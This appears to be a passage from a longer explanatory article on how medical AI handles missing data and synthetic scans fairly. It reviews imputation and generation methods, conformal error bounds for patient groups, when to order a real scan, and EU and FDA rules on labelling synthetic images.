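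They compared the trees with existing fairness methods that run on filled-in data. On records of US criminal defendants, the trees were more accurate than every other method at the same gap in false negatives. On census data, they tied with the best other method. On the survey of high-school students, the only one of the three datasets with naturally missing values, the trees were more accurate when the allowed gap was larger, but another method achieved a smaller gap. The trees work on tables, so a hospital would first have to convert its scans to measurements.

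Missing data in hospital records can be a strong signal about a patient's health. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) studied 20,000 patients, 35% of whom had no usable discharge summary. Of the patients with all four kinds of data, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the rest, probably because doctors document and scan sicker patients more.

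One model for predicting hospital outcomes receives the available data along with a list of what is missing, and it ignores the absent modalities. It reconstructs data only during training, when it hides a modality's features and predicts them from the others. After training, the researchers calculate how far off the predictions are on average for held-out patients with each pattern of missing data, and correct for it. The model's AUC was 0.773 for readmission, compared with 0.741 for the best competing method, and 0.868 for later admission to intensive care, compared with 0.845.

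The main objection is that people lack data for different reasons. Suppose 1,000 city patients have no scan because their doctors saw no need for one, and 5% of them have the disease. Another 100 patients have no scan because they live far from a scanner, and 20% of them have the disease. A model that knows only that the scan is missing will estimate the risk at about 6% for all 1,100, which is less than a third of the true risk for the remote patients.

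Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*, try to remove this signal instead of using it. In effect, they estimate the prediction under each pattern m of missing data and average over the patterns according to how common each one is:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, m) P(m)

A patient's own pattern then no longer shifts the prediction by itself. This raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that emphasises rare outcomes, by up to 3.19% for predicting death and 5.12% for predicting readmission.

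Both approaches improved overall scores, so those scores don't show which is better. The choice depends on whether the link between missing inputs and illness will hold where the model is used. That link may hold within one hospital for years but break when the model moves to a clinic without a scanner or when the hospital changes its rules for ordering tests.

### Filling only some of the blanks

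Some table cells are blank because no value exists, such as the battery life of a book or the salary of an unemployed person. *Learning What Not to Impute* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes Diff-Joint, a diffusion model designed to leave such cells empty and fill the rest. The model fills each blank several times, and widely varying results suggest that no ordinary value fits. It also learns to predict directly which blanks should stay empty, and it leaves a cell empty if either method indicates that it should. It then retrains on the updated table and repeats the process.

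On an artificial dataset in which 10% of ordinary values were also missing, Diff-Joint correctly left 92% of the meaningful blanks empty, and 73% of the blanks it left empty were meaningful. With 40% missing, these figures fell to 77% and 44%, so it should have filled more than half of the blanks it left empty. On emergency department records with 10% missing, it recovered the correct entry, including "blank", 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the best rival method. With 40% missing, it did worse than simpler methods (70% compared with 74%). The researchers created the meaningful blanks in both datasets by rule, which may have made them easier to detect than real ones.

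Answers also vary widely when a real value is hard to predict, so Diff-Joint might leave more blanks empty for a group with few patients in the training data if that group's values are harder to predict. The method also suits some missing data better than others, because some blanks have a true value, such as what a contrast scan would have shown if someone had taken it, and others have none, such as the battery life of a book.

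### Training on the right patients

If a generator makes larger errors for a group because the training data includes too few of its members, the best remedy is to collect more real data from that group. A cheaper remedy is to give the group's existing cases more weight in training.

In the earlier blood-test example, the recorded values came from 900 majority patients with a mean of 10 and 100 minority patients with a mean of 14. Counting each minority patient nine times gives the groups equal weight and raises the filled-in value from 10.4 to 12. The squared error rises from 4.16 to 8 for the majority and falls from 16.96 to 8 for the minority. The average error over everyone with a missing value falls from 11.84 to 8.

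Weighting nearly doubles the error for the majority. It also makes the estimate noisier, because the weighted sample contains only as much information as about 360 unweighted patients. The tradeoff may be milder for a generator that uses detailed scans of each patient, since it can learn different answers for different inputs. But weighting can't supply examples of a rare tumour that no minority patient in the data had, and balanced training did not remove the age and sex gaps that Du and colleagues found in accelerated MRI.

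*FairGen* generates synthetic images of rare combinations of disease and demographic group. Its diffusion model trains on these combinations more often, and a penalty discourages it from producing only images that resemble the majority. Physicians also choose the better of two candidate images for a given disease and group, and the model learns from their choices. A classifier then trains on both real and synthetic images, with extra weight on poorly served groups.

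The table shows the effect on a classifier for five skin diseases, trained on a collection in which only 10.6% of the images showed dark skin. The demographic parity gap reflects how much the classifier's diagnoses differ across skin tones, and the equal opportunity gap reflects how much its detection rate differs across skin tones among people who have the disease. Smaller gaps are better.

| Training images | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
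|---|---|---|
| Real only | 18.22 | 7.56 |
| Real plus ordinary Stable Diffusion | 25.04 | 8.19 |
| Real plus FairDiffusion, an earlier fairness method | 8.13 | 4.52 |
| Real plus FairGen | 4.51 | 2.70 |

Adding images from an ordinary generator widened both gaps, so synthetic data alone are not a remedy. FairGen narrowed both, although some of the improvement may come from the extra weighting in the classifier's training. The scale of the scores is also unclear. For brain MRI, the two gaps differ by exactly 1.00 for six of the seven methods, which would be unlikely if they were measured separately. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size.

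Experts also compared FairGen's images with real ones and picked the image that better showed the features of the disease. They preferred the synthetic image in 85% of the skin pairs, 55% of the chest X-ray pairs and 25% of the brain MRI pairs. The skin result may mean that the synthetic images look more typical than real disease. That would help in teaching, but a classifier trained on them could perform poorly on unusual cases.

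FairGen makes new training images rather than filling in a given patient's missing scan, so its success does not show that a fairer reconstruction is possible. It also makes single images, while a generator that fills in missing scans usually has to learn from matched scans of the same person.

### Modelling why the data are missing

More data will not correct a generator if the patients who have the scan differ from those who lack it. In the smudge example, 40% of patients with a faint smudge have a bright spot on the contrast scan. Suppose patients with a bright spot are sicker and twice as likely to miss the scan. Among patients who lack it, the probability of a bright spot is then

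(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.8 / 1.4 ≈ 57%

A generator that always draws the most probable value should now draw the spot instead of leaving it out.

*Missing Pattern Recognized Diffusion Imputation Model for Missing Not At Random* (Sim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds this reasoning into a diffusion model called PRDIM. A second network, the pattern recogniser, takes a completed record and predicts which of its values would have gone missing. While the diffusion model fills a gap, the recogniser steers it towards values that would explain the gap. Both networks then retrain on the completed records, and the cycle repeats.

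On stock prices with values removed by a non-random rule, PRDIM's average error was 0.254, compared with 0.406 for the best competing method. Removing the pattern recogniser raised the error only to 0.306, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from other changes to the training procedure. When values were missing at random, PRDIM's advantage on a second dataset was small.

The study also supports the earlier warning that an audit of patients who have the scan can understate the errors for those who don't. On electricity transformer readings, PRDIM's error was 0.124 for values the researchers hid at random for testing, but 0.663 for values the non-random rule had removed.

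None of these datasets was clinical. The recogniser is also trained on the diffusion model's guesses, because the true missing values aren't available, and several explanations for the gaps can fit the same records. In the smudge example, the probability is 40% if sicker patients miss the scan no more often than others, 57% if they miss it twice as often and 73% if they miss it four times as often. Developers can't tell which is right from the records of patients who had the scan, but they can at least report how much the result changes across plausible explanations.

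### Showing several reconstructions

A generator that performs posterior sampling can produce several scans, including alternatives that a single realistic scan would not show. In the smudge example, about 8 of 20 samples would show the bright spot. Sampling also represents demographic groups in proportion, provided that the prior fits the people concerned.

Generating only a few reconstructions can miss a rare finding. If each reconstruction has a 10% chance of showing a tumour, five will all miss it 59% of the time, and 20 will all miss it 12% of the time. But each one takes computing time, and few doctors would look through 20 versions of a brain scan.

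A downstream program can process every reconstruction that the model samples. Suppose it measures tumour volumes of 10, 11, 12, 18 and 19 cubic centimetres in five reconstructions. The average of 14 matches none of them, but the full list shows that the tumour's volume is probably either 10 to 12 or 18 to 19 cubic centimetres, and that the observed scans don't determine which.

An uncertainty map summarises the draws by colouring each point according to how much they differ there. It is quick to read but can hide a serious possibility. If a patient has a 50% chance of a small lesion that is equally likely to be in any of ten places, each place has only a 5% chance, and the map will be faint everywhere. Any error in the generator's prior affects both the map and the draws, so both can understate the uncertainty for a group that the prior fits badly.

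### Error bounds from held-out patients

Conformal prediction does not rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. It uses the errors that the model made on patients outside its training data. To put a 90% range around a tumour volume measured partly from synthetic scans, a developer would

1. run the program on n patients whose true volumes are known,
2. record the size of each error, and
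3. take the ⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉-th smallest error as the margin (the 90th smallest of 99, for example) and apply it on both sides of every new estimate.

If new patients come from the same population as the n patients, the range will contain the true volume at least 90% of the time. Kong, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, prove that this holds regardless of why the data are missing and for nearly any method of filling them in. Even a poor generator produces a valid range, though it may be wide.

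However, the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose nine in ten patients have every scan and the rest have a synthetic one. The errors follow a bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 cubic centimetre for complete cases and 2 for the others. The method gives everyone a margin of about 1.81 cubic centimetres, which covers 93% of complete cases but only 63% of those with a synthetic scan, for an overall average of 90%. Coverage also falls below 90% for a small demographic group if the program makes larger errors for its members.

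Uncertainty ranges do little to reveal false detail in an image. If a 90% range applies to each pixel separately, about 6,550 pixels in a 256 by 256 image can fall outside their ranges, far more than the 25 pixels in a false lesion of 5 by 5 pixels.

### What separate bounds for each group require

The direct solution is to calculate the margin separately for each group. In the example above, the margin would be 1.64 for complete cases and 3.29 for cases with a synthetic scan, and both groups would have 90% coverage.

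The MCCF system in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) works without reconstructing missing inputs. Each available modality contributes its own evidence for each possible answer, and an absent modality contributes none. The system then gives a set of possible answers, which grows when there is less evidence. On three real datasets, it reached its target coverage (how often the set contains the correct answer) for every combination of available modalities, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

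Every group needs its own held-out patients with known outcomes. A 90% margin requires at least 9 patients, a 95% margin 19 and a 99% margin 99. With fewer, the formula requires an error larger than any observed, so the range becomes infinite. Even at these minimums, actual coverage depends heavily on which patients happen to be held out. With 19 patients, a nominal 90% margin has a 1 in 20 chance of covering less than about 77% of future patients. With 1,000 patients, that figure rises to about 88%.

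Four MRI sequences can be present in 15 combinations. Splitting each combination into six demographic groups would make 90 subgroups, many of which would have very few patients in a typical hospital.

Some methods borrow information between groups. Kong and colleagues give more weight to held-out patients whose missing data resemble the new patient's. Their guarantee weakens as the borrowed patients become less similar, so the method depends on the assumption that they are similar enough. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports ranges about 30% narrower on average than those of earlier methods on artificial data with 1,023 patterns of missing values. All three methods group patients by which data they lack, so a hospital that wants equal coverage by sex or race would have to add those groups and record them reliably.

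The held-out patients must also resemble the new ones. If a developer calibrates the margin on patients whose scans were deliberately hidden, the margin may be too narrow for patients who were too ill to be scanned. Equal coverage also does not make the results equally useful, because a range twice as wide gives a doctor less to act on, even when it correctly reflects greater uncertainty.

### When to get the real scan

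Automatic checks catch only some of the errors that remain. AFM2's verifier can reject a candidate that contradicts the observed data, but no checker of this kind can detect a false tumour that fits all the observed scans. Training a model to decline, as TIDE does, helps when the input is absent or clearly wrong.

In *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI*, a proposal from a 2026 AAAI symposium, Hou, Moraros and colleagues suggest sorting cases by difficulty. A fast model estimates the missing modality's features many times with random parts of the network switched off. If the estimates vary more than they do for 95% of complete cases, or if the decision is high-stakes, such as planning surgery, a diffusion model generates the missing data in detail. Hou and colleagues say the system should ideally give no answer when nearly everything is missing.

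In a test on 1,679 patients with colorectal cancer, parts of the fast model correctly ranked pairs of patients by survival 81% of the time with a learned placeholder for missing data and 71% of the time with zeros. The routing has not yet been tested, and its logic is doubtful. High uncertainty often means that the observed data do not determine the answer. In that case, a better generator will only produce a more convincing guess, and the patient needs a real scan.

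A calculation can show when a scan is worth getting. Suppose treating a patient whose tumour has not returned does 1 unit of harm, and failing to treat one whose tumour has returned does 5. If the probability of a recurrence is 40%, treating does 0.6 units of harm on average and not treating does 2. A scan that showed for certain whether the tumour had returned would prevent up to 0.6 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if its cost and risk are lower than that. If the probability is 1%, not treating does 0.05 units of harm on average, so the scan can prevent at most that much. A synthetic scan may help a doctor estimate the probability, but it can't show for certain whether the tumour has returned.

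A hospital could generate several reconstructions of a missing scan and order the real one whenever they would lead to different treatments. This fails if the generator makes the same mistake every time, so high-stakes decisions need a real scan even when the reconstructions agree. For patients who can't have contrast, the alternatives are a different type of scan, a biopsy or a repeat examination a few weeks later.

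### Labels and regulation

A label has to reach every person and program that uses the image. A doctor needs a visible mark on the picture, since a note in a separate report can get lost. A downstream program needs a machine-readable flag, ideally one for each modality, so it can give the synthetic scan less weight or reject it. Anyone who later builds a training set needs the same flag to leave synthetic scans out. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, has an optional field that marks an image as synthetic, but the field has no effect if the receiving program ignores it.

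Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images to label the output in a machine-readable form. It exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input, an exemption that might cover light denoising but is unlikely to cover a contrast scan generated from scratch. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health. These duties take effect in stages.

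The US FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for demographic subgroups and explain a device's known limitations to users. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and this document covers AI devices in general rather than synthesised scans. A manufacturer could follow it by reporting average image error for men and for women, without counting how many tumours its generator falsely adds or removes in each group.
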